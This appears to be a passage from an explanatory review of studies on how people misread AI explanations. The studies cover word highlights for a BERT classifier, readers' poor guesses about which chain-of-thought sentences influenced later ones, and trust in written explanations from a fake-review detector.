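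People followed the highlights that LIME supplied for a BERT classifier, and 67 percent of the first words they replaced were among the most strongly highlighted fifth. Yet they flipped 14.4 percent of predictions, compared with 15.0 percent for people without highlights. People given Integrated Gradients highlights flipped 23.6 percent, but the benefit disappeared once the highlights were removed.

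Trying the highlighted words first isn't necessarily a misreading, because it is sensible when every edit gets instant feedback. But it didn't help with LIME. The most helpful explanation combined highlighting based on a simpler model that imitated BERT with a list of the words that model associated most strongly with each class. People who had practised with both later flipped 31.6 percent of predictions without help, compared with 12.4 percent for those who had practised with no explanation. The list was a global explanation, a type the five-question taxonomy leaves out.

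### Misread reasoning and rationales

Readers of a model's written reasoning may assume that each step depends on the earlier steps that seem to support it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from two models' reasoning and checked whether a later sentence changed. They asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had made the difference. People were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

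In one example, a model solving a problem about sprints wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that mentioned the same distance did not change this later sentence, probably because the number was also in the question. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change the later sentence.

Even when at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40 percent of the time. The test used simple arithmetic problems and concerned what the model writes next, not whether its final answer would change. But it shows that reading a chain of thought is a poor way to find out which steps influenced later ones.

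People may also read an explanation of a classifier as a verdict on the text. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare highlighted words with written explanations from a system that detects fake reviews. One participant said "it shows whether the review is good". Others wanted to know how the system had reached its decision, and many combined the two.

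Participants strongly preferred the written explanations and found them more trustworthy. This is not surprising, because Naveed and colleagues had designed them around the cues people use to spot fake reviews. The team did not measure whether the explanations were faithful to the classifier, so this trust may have been misplaced.
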